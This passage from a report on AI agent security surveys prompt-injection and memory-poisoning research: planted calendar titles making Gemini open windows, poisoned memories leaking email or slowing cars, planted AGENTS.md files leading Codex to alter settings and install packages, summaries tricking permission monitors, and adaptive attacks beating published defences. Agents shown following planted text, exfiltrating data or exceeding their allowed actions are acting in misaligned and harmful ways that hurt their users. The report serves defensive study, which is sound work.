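| Read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting | 21 |

A permission scope is a type of access that a connector requests from a service, such as reading or editing files. The 86 new scopes were concentrated in a few connectors. In PromptArmor's examples, Slack went from 1 scope to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox added 8. If the total counts scopes in the same way, these three account for 57 of the 86, so at most 32 connectors, a little over 1% of the sample, requested new scopes. The 21 read-only connectors that gained write access make up less than 1%.

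However, connectors can become more powerful without a new scope. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24 during the study. The number of tools that could write rose from 3 to 10, and the number marked as destructive rose from 0 to 4. The same planted instruction that could once have made an agent misread a file might now make it delete one. PromptArmor found that users were rarely notified of such changes or asked to consent again.

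The 283 connectors that began adding instructions used a new field in ChatGPT that passes a connector's text directly into the model's context. Most used it to help the agent operate the connector. One, from Aleph, told agents to submit feedback whenever a tool gave poor results, and that feedback could include the user's data. PromptArmor, which sells connector monitoring, counted changes, not attacks. Most of the changes may be ordinary product development, but each one makes an earlier security review less complete.

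Connectors can also send data further than the user expects. Antipov reports a separate check in which PromptArmor found that 189 of 487 Claude connectors could pass requests to other AI providers.

Asking the user to confirm each risky action can guard against outdated approvals only if the software can distinguish the user's clicks from those that another program generates. A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, that came to light in July 2026 let another extension in the same browser forge the user's click. An attacker who can do this does not need to persuade the model or the user.

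### What the July 2026 revision of MCP enforces

The Model Context Protocol project published a major revision of its standard on 28 July 2026. Its strictest new security rules concern credentials. When a user connects an agent to a service, an authorization server checks the user's identity and issues a credential that lets the agent act for that user. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires the agent's software to store each credential with the identity of the server that issued it, and never to use it with a different authorization server. If the authorization server's response includes the issuer's name, the software must also check that name before completing the connection. Servers "should" include the name but do not have to, so this check will not always happen.

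An earlier rule deals with malicious connectors more directly. Since June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) has required client software to state which service a credential is for, to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. These rules apply only where a connector uses authorization. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, notes that the protocol does not require authentication by default, and cites an April scan that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet.

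The revision also begins to retire sampling, a feature that lets a connector ask the user's model to generate text. One of its settings lets a connector request that material from all other connectors be included in the model's context, which would make harvesting data easier. Both remain in the standard for now because, under a new policy, the project gives developers at least twelve months before removing a feature.

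Other changes leave more work to developers. The protocol no longer maintains sessions, which linked a series of requests to one connection. A connector that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now issues a handle, a string that the agent passes back as an ordinary tool input. The handle is therefore likely to be in the model's context, where planted text could get the model to reveal it or swap it for another. Kale, who builds agent systems, warns that a stolen handle works as a credential, though this is true only if the connector doesn't check who sent it. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to limit what each handle can do, validate it and make it expire.

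The revision does little about connectors that change after approval. Client software can ask to be notified when a connector's list of tools changes, but none of the revision's listed changes requires the software to seek the user's approval again, and none adds a check on what a description or result says. Developers can now define the structure of inputs and results with a wider range of rules, which could leave less room for planted text, but they can still accept free text.

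### What sandboxing and code signing can stop

| Attack | Code signing or pinning | Sandboxing |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced plugin code | Stops it if the agent verifies what it installed | Limits what the code can reach |
| Forged click | No effect if the other extension is correctly signed | Stops it only if the browser keeps the extensions apart |
| New tools or permissions on a remote connector | No effect unless the approval covers the tool list | No effect on actions inside the connected service |
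| Poisoned description | Can fix the wording but cannot judge it | No effect |
| Planted text in a result | No effect | No effect |
| Cross-tool harvesting | No effect | No effect if the data leaves through the tool's normal connection |

The attacks in the last three rows can work through text alone, even if all the software is genuine and confined to its sandbox. New permissions increase the harm that such text can cause, though they do not influence the model directly.

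Chu's survey includes a theorem that a control in one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. This fits the table, since a signature check examines code but not a customer's review. But a control can limit an attack without detecting it. For example, Anthropic's restriction on following links works without identifying malicious pages.

Signing can help more with poisoned descriptions than with the other two text-based attacks. A vendor could sign the exact wording that a reviewer approved, and the agent could reject any other version. This would stop a tool from loading a different description at run time. It would also create a lot of work. PromptArmor counted between 120 and 225 rewritten descriptions in most weeks of its study, and someone would have to read each one and decide whether a tool now described as necessary before another tool really is.

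## How stored memory and instruction files carry an attack into later sessions

Planted text in a tool's result normally affects an agent only while it stays in the context. If the agent saves the text, the attack can continue in later sessions, even after the user removes the connector that delivered it. Coding agents load instruction and configuration files when a session starts, so these files act as memory too.

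### The life of a memory entry

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which agents write to long-term memory. An agent may follow an instruction in its context to save something. Its system prompt may instruct it to save anything relevant, which leaves the model to judge what is relevant. When a session grows long, the model may summarise it and store the summary, which is called compaction. Some agents also save the procedure from a completed task as a skill and follow it when a similar task comes up. In all four cases, the context may contain outside text when the agent writes to memory, so an attacker can influence what is saved without having access to the memory store.

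*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways that agents store and retrieve this material. One design keeps a list of facts about the user and puts the whole list into the system prompt at every turn. Another cuts past conversations into short pieces and retrieves the eight that best match the user's latest message. Mem0, a popular open-source system, uses a model to extract facts from each turn and merge them with those already stored. The simplest design keeps the conversation history in the context and drops the oldest part when space runs out.

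Outside content usually starts being treated as a user's preference when the agent saves it to memory. Suppose a web page includes a note that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. While the page is in the context, its label as a tool result at least shows where the note came from. In one of Dash and colleagues' examples, the agent then stores such a note as a fact about the user, and current systems have no robust way to record its origin.

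Retrieval can give the note even more authority, because many systems place memories in the system prompt, which models are trained to trust most. Defences that inspect tool results no longer apply there. In the greenhouse example, a sentence from one forecast could become a saved note that the owner likes low temperatures at night. The agent might then act on that note even when the weather connector returned a genuine forecast.

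### How often poisoning works

Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent did an ordinary task that involved material containing the attacker's text. The researchers checked whether the agent had saved the attacker's message, and then whether the saved entry affected its answer to a related request in a new session.

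| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: saved entries that took effect | HERMES: saved | HERMES: saved entries that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tells the agent to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| The same, but triggered by a common reply from the user | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repeated claim that a summary is likely to keep | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact worded as ordinary information | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
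| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Harmful step that the agent saves as part of a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives a complete success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' design, since both used the same model. HERMES saves material more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool.

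Detectors built for prompt injection missed many of the attacks. The best of the four tested caught 68% and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary information. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not improve its overall detection rate.

The study used only one model, and for email, Slack and web tasks the researchers supplied the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of having a tool fetch it. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes a separate July experiment in which researchers sent emails to a real inbox connected to an agent. The emails passed the spam filters, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the planted instructions without warning the user.

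### An attack that waits

Das and colleagues studied an attack that stays dormant until the user mentions something valuable. The attacker sends one email to a user whose assistant can read and send mail. The assistant reads the email and saves the instructions in it. When the user later discusses finances, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents, the saved instructions lead the assistant to email the user's message to the attacker.

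The researchers built a simulated assistant and used a program to refine the attack emails over up to 40 rounds. The attacker knew the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory design, and in 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini. Emails refined against GPT-5-mini also worked on the larger GPT-5 in 70% of runs when the assistant's memory retrieved pieces of past conversations, but in none when it used Mem0.

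The attack's success rate did not fall steadily as the number of harmless sessions grew. It depended heavily on the order of those sessions, so the individual percentages are imprecise. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) also found that all five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though the effects differed substantially.

Das and colleagues then tested four defences. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the attack was triggered after 100 sessions. The third column shows the average success rate on seven kinds of legitimate task with the type of memory that retrieves pieces of past conversations.

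| Defence | Attack success across memory designs | Legitimate tasks completed | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 99% | Nothing |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5–10% | 89% | Recall of the assistant's earlier suggestions |
| Save nothing more once a session has read email | 0–5% | 71% | Memories from work that involves the inbox |
| Cut each entry to 80 characters | 20–85% | 89% | Details in longer entries |
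| Label entries by origin and block sending | 0% | 71% | Sending in any session that reads email or a labelled memory |

For comparison, an assistant with no memory completed 18% of the tasks.

The last defence provably blocks sending in any session where a planted memory entry acts. The runtime labels a session untrusted once the session reads email, and every memory the session then writes inherits the label. A later session that retrieves such a memory also becomes untrusted, and the runtime blocks all sending from it. The block is in place before the planted entry can act, because the entry has to be retrieved first.

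The proof assumes that labels always follow the content, so it does not cover an agent that copies untrusted material into an unlabelled entry. It also covers only sending, so a false memory could still distort the advice the assistant gives its user.

### Permissions that change in a summary

Compaction can alter an agent's permissions within a single long session. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines monitors that derive permissions from the user's request. One monitor, Progent, uses a model to turn the request into a list of permitted tools and values, and refuses any call outside the list. It assumes that the user wrote the latest user message.

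After compaction, a message labelled as the user's may be a summary written by a model. Claude Code and Codex inserted the summary as a user message in all 1,108 recorded automatic compactions. The summary combines the user's words with material from documents and tools, so all of it is labelled as the user's.

In one banking example, a user asks about spending in March. The agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer. When the session is compacted, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent then derives new permissions from the summary, and they allow that transfer.

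The researchers had modified Progent to derive new permissions for each request. Fixing the list of permissions at the first request would avoid the problem, but the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed list, compared with 41 of 60 with new permissions each time.

An attacker can succeed without planting an instruction. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked about a notice that contained a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

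A summary can also leave out a limit. Of 410 banking summaries that did not mention the attacker's account, 78 still led to permissions that allowed the attacker's transfer, because they did not restrict the recipient.

Better summaries cannot fully solve this. Recent models flagged planted instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address, but they rarely flagged an account number presented as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any checker that sees only text. Let p(genuine) be the probability that it approves a payment when a legitimate source wrote the account record, and p(forged) the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then:

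p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ D

D is the total variation distance, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the text of forged records differs from that of genuine ones. If the attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine records, and nothing else in the text reveals the author, D is zero and the checker will approve forged records as often as genuine ones.

The proposed remedy gives the monitor and the agent different inputs. The runtime attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and keeps the messages unchanged when the session is compacted into a summary. The agent still reads the summary, but the monitor reads only the complete, ordered list of tagged messages and blocks every action if a check fails. In 40 attacked sessions rerun this way, no attacker action succeeded, and checking took less than half a millisecond per request. However, if the user tells the agent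 to pay whatever account a document names, the monitor still cannot determine whether the document is genuine.

OpenAI made a simpler change on 15 October, when Codex's automatic reviewer began attributing summaries to the assistant. The researchers tested this by rewriting a saved summary to list a payment as pending from the user. The earlier reviewer approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the new one approved none. But the researchers' own version of this rule failed when an attacker replayed old messages through a session or memory file that the agent could edit.

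### Instruction and configuration files

Developers use instruction files, such as AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, to tell coding agents about a project and how to work on it. An agent loads the file at the start of each session, so anyone who can write to the file can influence every session that loads it.

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack of this kind on a customer's computer. The company's software had stopped a coding agent from installing a malicious package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file that was disguised as ordinary engineering notes and saved in the Downloads folder. Websites can save files to that folder without a click, and the researchers showed that an attack can work this way, but nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer.

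Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that Codex obeys a planted instruction file only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. When given any task in that folder, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the attacker's package in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malware. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, ran the attacker's command. Deleting the planted file would not reverse that change.

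Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers wrote a different file, which presented a settings change as the setup for a company's internal gateway. The change sent the agent's requests, including the user's login token, to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, but the attack worked in about half of the attempts.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to follow these files. That may be true of reading the file, but it does not explain why an agent following it should be able to change settings for the whole computer. The Jeep had a similar weakness, in that its chip software could be replaced.

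Some malicious configuration files can cause harm even if no model misreads them. Google Cloud describes one, in a folder named as a coding challenge, that a code editor processes when the user opens the project. The file was designed to download code from the internet and run it on the user's computer. Security products missed it for several days, and Google linked it to an attacker the company was already tracking.

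### Defences at each step

| Defence | Step it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before saving | Writing | Interruptions for the user |
| Origin labels | Storage, summarising and retrieval | Blocks some legitimate actions |
| Separate stores by trust | Retrieval | Less personalisation from email and documents |
| Expiry | Later retrieval | Useful preferences disappear too |
| Rollback | Recovery | Loses good entries saved since the attack |

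Approval works best for claims the user can judge. Most people would notice if a stored note misstated their preferences, but few could tell whether a stored rule about the company network was genuine.

Origin labels help only if summaries keep them. Fei and colleagues cite a proof by Louck that an agent's own summaries can hide where material came from, so the system has to fix the origin when it first writes the entry. The safe rule is to label a whole summary untrusted if any of its sources is. Under Das and colleagues' policy, a session that retrieves one labelled memory also labels everything it writes afterward, so an assistant that works mainly with email could gradually lose the ability to send anything without the user's help.

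If an agent stored outside material separately from what the user said, it could consult that material without treating it as the user's wishes. Jing and colleagues suggest that partitioning memory this way may be more durable than general filtering. The closest equivalent that has been measured is saving only the user's messages, which cut Gemini's success at recalling its own earlier suggestions from 95% to 25%. A travel assistant with this restriction would remember a seat preference the user had stated, but not one it had learned from old booking confirmations.

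Neither Dash and colleagues nor Das and colleagues tested expiry or rollback. Expiry could shorten an attack but not prevent it, because the dormant email attack also worked when the user raised a sensitive topic in the next session.

Rollback requires knowing when the poisoning happened and which later entries depend on it. This is difficult in HERMES, which treats each error-free run of a skill as confirmation and builds later versions on the poisoned steps. Jing and colleagues note that rollback is even harder when several agents share a memory. Restoring an agent's memory also would not undo a change to its settings or recall an email it had already sent.

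## When a compromised assistant can move physical equipment

Deleting a planted instruction does not undo physical actions it has already caused, such as an assistant opening a window while the owner is out. Researchers used planted instructions to get a home assistant to open windows in early 2025, and assistants in cars have since gained control of some of the vehicle's equipment.

### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

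Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked three versions of Google's assistant: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. The assistant could read the user's email, calendar and files. On a phone, it could also operate lights, heating and other household equipment through Google Home.

The attacker needed only the victim's email address, to which they sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Google Calendar automatically adds invitations from everyone or only from known senders, depending on the user's settings. The researchers doubted that many people would choose stricter settings, and noted that the attacker could be someone the victim knows, such as a former friend.

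Google had already separated the assistant's parts from one another. A central model, the orchestrator, planned each task and assigned steps to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for Google Home. Only the orchestrator could start an agent. Each agent's context was private, and the orchestrator received only the agent's output.

The attack got past this separation in four steps:

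1. The user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, and the orchestrator started the calendar agent.
2. The calendar agent returned the list of meetings. The attacker's title was on the list, so it entered the orchestrator's context.
3. The planted text told the orchestrator to wait until the user typed a common reply, such as "thanks".
4. When the user thanked Gemini, the orchestrator started the Google Home agent and had it open the windows.

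In other tests, the same method switched on the boiler or the lights. No agent read another's context or started another agent, so Google's restrictions worked as designed. The attack still succeeded because the calendar agent has to return text that other people wrote, just as the weather connector in the greenhouse example has to return a forecast.

The study covers 14 attack scenarios in five classes:

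| Class | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Planted text that affects one session | Offensive replies, spam, phishing |
| Planted text saved to long-term memory | Disinformation |
| Misuse of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events |
| Use of a different Google agent | Opening windows, switching on the boiler, switching lights |
| Opening other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video through Zoom, leaking meeting titles, leaking emails, a worm that spreads by email |

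The evidence for these scenarios varies. For disinformation, Nassi and colleagues relied on another researcher's earlier demonstration. They describe phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks they had carried out. They also list shared documents as a possible route of attack, but the attacks they explain in detail all used invitations or emails. They tested only their own accounts and did not publish success rates, so the study shows that these attacks were possible but not how reliable they were.

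The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. By late June, Google had made the assistant ask the user to approve potentially risky operations, including those that control devices. Google had also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out planted instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations, and concluded that the defences worked against them.

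Google called the attacks "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had recorded videos of them. The paper does not include an independent retest of the fixes. The assistants used models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so the study is weak evidence about how Google's current assistant would respond.

For physical equipment, the approval step is probably the most important change. A planted title can still influence the model, but the windows stay closed unless the user agrees to open them. This protection works only if the user reads the approval request and notices that they never asked to open the windows.

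### Scoring the threat with the car industry's method

Nassi and colleagues judged how serious each attack was by adapting the threat analysis and risk assessment method in ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. An assessor identifies what needs protection and who might attack it, then grades each threat's likelihood and impact. The assessor uses a matrix to combine the two grades into a risk rating, then repeats the rating with defences in place.

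In the adapted version, likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. For opening the windows, the scores were:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | An ordinary laptop or phone is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | The attacker needs the computing skills of a graduate |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | The attacker can send an invitation at any time |
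| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the victim's email address |
| Preparation time | 3 | Less than a day |
| User interaction | 2 | The victim has to make a common request, such as asking about meetings |

The likelihood is therefore:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Scores from 2.4 to 3 count as "very likely". The assessor then grades the financial, operational, safety and privacy impacts separately and takes the worst grade as the overall impact. Opening the windows costs the victim no money directly, and the victim can easily close them again. The safety impact is "severe" because a burglar could climb in. The privacy impact, and therefore the overall impact, is "critical" because someone could photograph the occupant.

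This part of the matrix gives the risk:

| | Moderate impact | Severe impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Low | Medium | Medium |

A very likely attack with critical impact is a critical risk, but this rating depends on the privacy grade. On safety alone, the risk would be very high. Lowering any likelihood score by one point would also reduce the risk to very high, because the average would fall to 2.33, which counts as "likely". An assessor could justify that change, because the attacker also has to know or guess that the victim has motorised windows connected to Google Home. The safety scale is also coarse, since it gives switching on a boiler the same grade as showing the user offensive text.

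Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but 10 of the 14 ratings they list (71%) are in that range. The reported figure matches 11 of 15, so they probably counted the two ways of starting a Zoom stream separately.

They then rescored the threats on the assumption that developers adopted five defences:

- keeping the agents' contexts separate
- limiting how many agents or tools can run in one step
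- screening inputs and outputs with fixed rules
- asking the user to confirm operations that involve outside data
- comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside data

The researchers estimated that an attacker would then need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The new average was about 1.17, which counts as "unlikely". No threat remained above medium, with six rated medium, four low and four very low.

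These lower ratings are estimates, since the researchers did not test the five defences together. The "unlikely" range ends at 1.2, so one more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and make opening the windows a high risk again.

The scores may also overstate the effect of some defences. The attack succeeded even though Google already kept the agents' contexts separate. Limiting each step to one agent would not have stopped it either, because the calendar agent ran in response to one message and the Google Home agent in response to the next. Confirmation addresses the attack more directly, as long as the assistant still treats the session as affected by outside data when the user sends another message.

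### One false memory and a slower car

The highest safety grade in the Gemini study is for outcomes that could kill someone, such as an attacker taking over a car while the user is driving. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, examined how an attack might influence a car whose driving decisions partly depend on language models. They proposed a design with three parts:

- The **personal agent** talks to the driver, remembers preferences and uses outside services such as maps. It produces a general description of what the driver wants.
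- The **driving-strategy agent** combines that description with information about the road and traffic. It proposes actions such as a target speed, a lane change or a route.
- The **safety check** is ordinary software with fixed rules. It compares each proposal with limits on acceleration, distance from other objects, road geometry and traffic law. It can approve the proposal, ask for a new one or substitute a more cautious action.

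Neither agent can operate the steering or brakes directly.

In a December 2025 experiment, researchers added one false entry to the personal agent's memory: the car should stay below about 45 km/h because of minor internal problems. They ran eight driving scenarios, some routine and some urgent, with the language model Llama 3.1 and compared the target speeds with and without the entry.

The false entry lowered the target speeds from 80 to 90 km/h to between 30 and 60 km/h. In one scenario, the target dropped from 80 to 40 km/h although the driver wanted the same thing. The safety check approved every result. The agents did not apply the false 45 km/h limit exactly, since some of the new speeds were above it and others well below. An attacker could slow the car down this way but might not be able to choose its speed.

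A second test gave the driving-strategy agent false information from roadside equipment and left the memory unchanged. One false claim was that maintenance work had reduced the speed limit from 80 to 40 km/h. The target speed fell in all four scenarios, and the check again approved the new speeds. Two high-speed cases dropped from about 90 km/h to 36 and 54, and a residential one dropped from 45 to 9.

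The experiment was small, and Llama 3.1 is an old model. Eslami and Yu also assumed the attacker could already write to the car's memory, so they did not test the harder step of getting a false entry saved. They did not run a car at the target speeds, even in simulation, and left that to future work. The results show how a false memory could influence driving, but not how likely such an attack is or what would happen on the road.

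The researchers also used their judgement to rate the severity of 15 types of attack on a scale from 4 to 16. Memory poisoning scores 4 in a car that a person drives with help from a simple assistant, and 15 in a self-driving car with highly autonomous agents. The scores differ mainly because a human driver can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a self-driving car may act on it.

### What a fixed-rule check can catch

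The check approved the lower speeds because they broke none of its rules. Let *x* be the measured state of the car and its surroundings, and let *S(x)* be the set of actions that the rules allow in that state. The check approves a proposed action *a* exactly when:

*a* ∈ *S(x)*

On a clear road, 80 km/h and 40 km/h can both be in *S(x)*. The check has no memory of its own and does not assess why the driving-strategy agent chose a speed, so it treats a speed based on the driver's wishes the same as one based on a false memory.

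Such a check still guarantees that even an attacker who completely controls both agents can obtain only actions in *S(x)*. If the rules are well designed, the check will block a proposal to accelerate toward an obstacle or take a bend too fast, however persuasive the planted text is.

The guarantee depends on accurate measurements. Eslami and Yu point out that an attacker with access to the car's internal network could falsify its speed or braking data. The check would then apply correct rules to false data, as the Jeep's control units would if an attacker forged the speed reading. A check without memory could also miss a harmful pattern of permitted actions, such as repeated braking and accelerating, because it assesses each action separately.

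The reduced speeds that Eslami and Yu call physically safe are safe only in a narrow sense. A car at 36 km/h among vehicles travelling at 90 km/h could cause a rear-end collision. A fixed minimum speed would prevent this, but it would also stop the car from slowing down for a real fault or roadworks. The rule cannot separate an attack from a legitimate case because the car slows down in both.

Fixed rules work better when an action is almost never legitimate in a given situation, such as turning off a car's headlights while driving at night. In February 2026, a driver on a highway in China at night used a voice command to turn off the reading lights in a Lynk & Co Z20, and the headlights went off too. Global Times reports that attempts to turn them back on failed and that the car hit a guardrail. According to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*,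 the company confirmed the fault and apologised the next day.

Nobody attacked the car, and it is unclear whether its voice system used a language model. The company responded with a software update that lets drivers turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. The update would also work against an attacker, because it blocks the voice command whether it came from a misunderstanding, a planted instruction or the driver. Drivers lose very little, since they rarely have a good reason to turn off the headlights by voice while driving. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that owners' tests suggested similar flaws in other brands.

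For actions that are sometimes legitimate, a check could also consider where the information behind a proposal came from. In *CyberLLM*, Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026) describe a guard for a system that finds and repairs security flaws in cars. Before each action, the guard checks that every input behind it came from an authenticated source, that the action fits the system's objective, and that it writes only to trusted destinations.

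A similar rule could reject a lower speed that is based on an unauthenticated memory entry. However, the published results for CyberLLM measure how well it finds flaws in code, not how well the guard stops attacks. Knowing the source also does not establish that the information is true, because a compromised roadside unit could send a false speed limit with a valid signature.

Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, address this problem for language models that summarise road messages or assist traffic operators. In their design, the model must produce output in a fixed format, and software checks it against policy before anything else can use it. They report no unsafe responses in 500 multi-turn adversarial trials, with a delay of at most 118 milliseconds. They used simulated data and excluded collision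 avoidance and direct vehicle control, where the time limits are much stricter.

A check also has to come after the last point where an attacker could alter the command. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, describes an attacker who intercepts traffic between a robot and a language model on a remote server. The attacker can alter the sensor data going to the model, which is a form of indirect prompt injection, or the commands coming back. A check on the server will miss altered commands, but a check on the robot can still block those that break its rules.

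Blocking an action is not always safe for a machine that is already moving. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests driving models that take images and text as input. It inserts a short instruction into the text telling the model to ignore everything else and give a meaningless reply, and reports that even minimal instructions of this kind could make the models stop producing useful driving decisions.

They name entertainment systems as one possible route for such an attack, but they placed the text directly in the model's input and did not attack a real car. A fixed-rule check could easily reject a meaningless reply, but the car would then need another way to keep driving or stop safely. For this reason, the check in Eslami and Yu's design can substitute its own cautious action.

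### What assistants in cars can control in 2026

Language-model assistants are now common in new cars. Kumar, Tapwal and Maple (2026), in *DriveSafe*, name Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Tesla, Renault, General Motors and Volkswagen among the manufacturers that have introduced them or are working on them. The documentation for two assistants available in 2026 lists these functions:

| | Rivian Assistant | Grok in Tesla cars |
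|---|---|---|
| Settings related to driving | Drive mode, ride height, navigation | Navigation |
| Other equipment | Front trunk, climate, seat heating | Climate, glovebox |
| Communication and media | Text messages, calls, questions about media | Calls, music |
| Calendar | Can read and edit Google Calendar | Not listed |
| Steering or brakes | Not listed | Not listed |

Rivian's *New Software* describes the assistant as directly connected to the vehicle's systems. Drive mode and ride height can affect how a car handles, so they are closer to safety-critical functions than seat heating. Rivian's pages do not explain which commands the car rejects while moving. This matters for the front trunk, which could block the driver's view if it opened at speed.

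Tesla has expanded Grok's control in stages. When the company introduced Grok in July 2025, the assistant could not control any part of the car. Release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.6.5* describe its control as limited to navigation. Electrek's *Tesla's 2026 Summer Update* reports that Grok can now also adjust the climate settings and open the glovebox. Tesla's *Voice Commands* lists conventional voice commands that cover more equipment, including the windscreen wipers and the charging port.

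If a driver-assistance system is following the planned route, an attacker who controls navigation can also change where the car turns by setting a new destination. The assistance system still carries out each manoeuvre, much as the lower layers do in Eslami and Yu's design, so the attacker would not control the steering directly.

Rivian's assistant has the same basic abilities that made the Gemini attack possible. It can read a calendar that other people may be able to add text to, and it can operate physical equipment. It also reads and summarises text messages, which anyone with the owner's phone number could send. An attack might still fail, since the assistant may have defences that Rivian has not described. The calendar connection and the assistant's memory are also off by default, according to release notes published by RivianTrackr.

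No real attack is known to have gone from a language-model assistant to a car's steering or brakes. In October, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) still used the 2015 Jeep as its example of how an entertainment system could provide a route to the brakes. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such attacks are impossible, because researchers may not have tried them and manufacturers do not have to publish every flaw they find.

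The limited functions of current assistants are a better reason to think such an attack would be difficult. Planted text cannot make an assistant call a braking tool it doesn't have, so an attacker would also need a flaw in the software between the assistant and the car's controls, like those in the Jeep and the Leaf. Planted text would then be a new way into the entertainment system, but the attacker would still have to get past the gateway and other barriers to reach the brakes.

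## Can the model be made to ignore planted instructions?

Most of the attacks on agents described so far depend on a model following text it should have treated as data. If a model reliably ignored such text, an agent would need much less isolation between its connectors and its decisions. Models have become far more resistant to planted instructions since 2025, but whether they are resistant enough depends on what the agent can do.

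### Training, marking and screening

Developers train models to give the system prompt and the user's message more authority than a tool's result, an approach called an instruction hierarchy. The training uses examples in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and rewards responses that complete the user's task without carrying out the planted instruction. It has to reward completing the task as well as resisting the instruction, because a model that ignored everything in a tool's result would be safe from planted instructions but unable to use the tool's information.

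The quality of this training depends on the attacks in the examples. OpenAI generates these attacks with an automated attacker, GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other.

Without changing the model, software can put special markers between trusted and untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model reads the request last.

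Classifiers are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. They can screen a tool's result before the main model reads it, or the main model's output before the runtime acts on it. A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate text.

All three methods make an attack less likely to succeed, but none sets a fixed limit on what a successful attack can do. They also target instructions, so they offer little protection against false facts, such as a false forecast in the greenhouse example.

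### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests reveal little about security, because a real attacker would study the defence and change the attack. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one.

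In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes attack text, scores how close each attempt came to succeeding, and uses the best attempts to write the next batch. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

Most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content. The other ten dealt with prompt injection:

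| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
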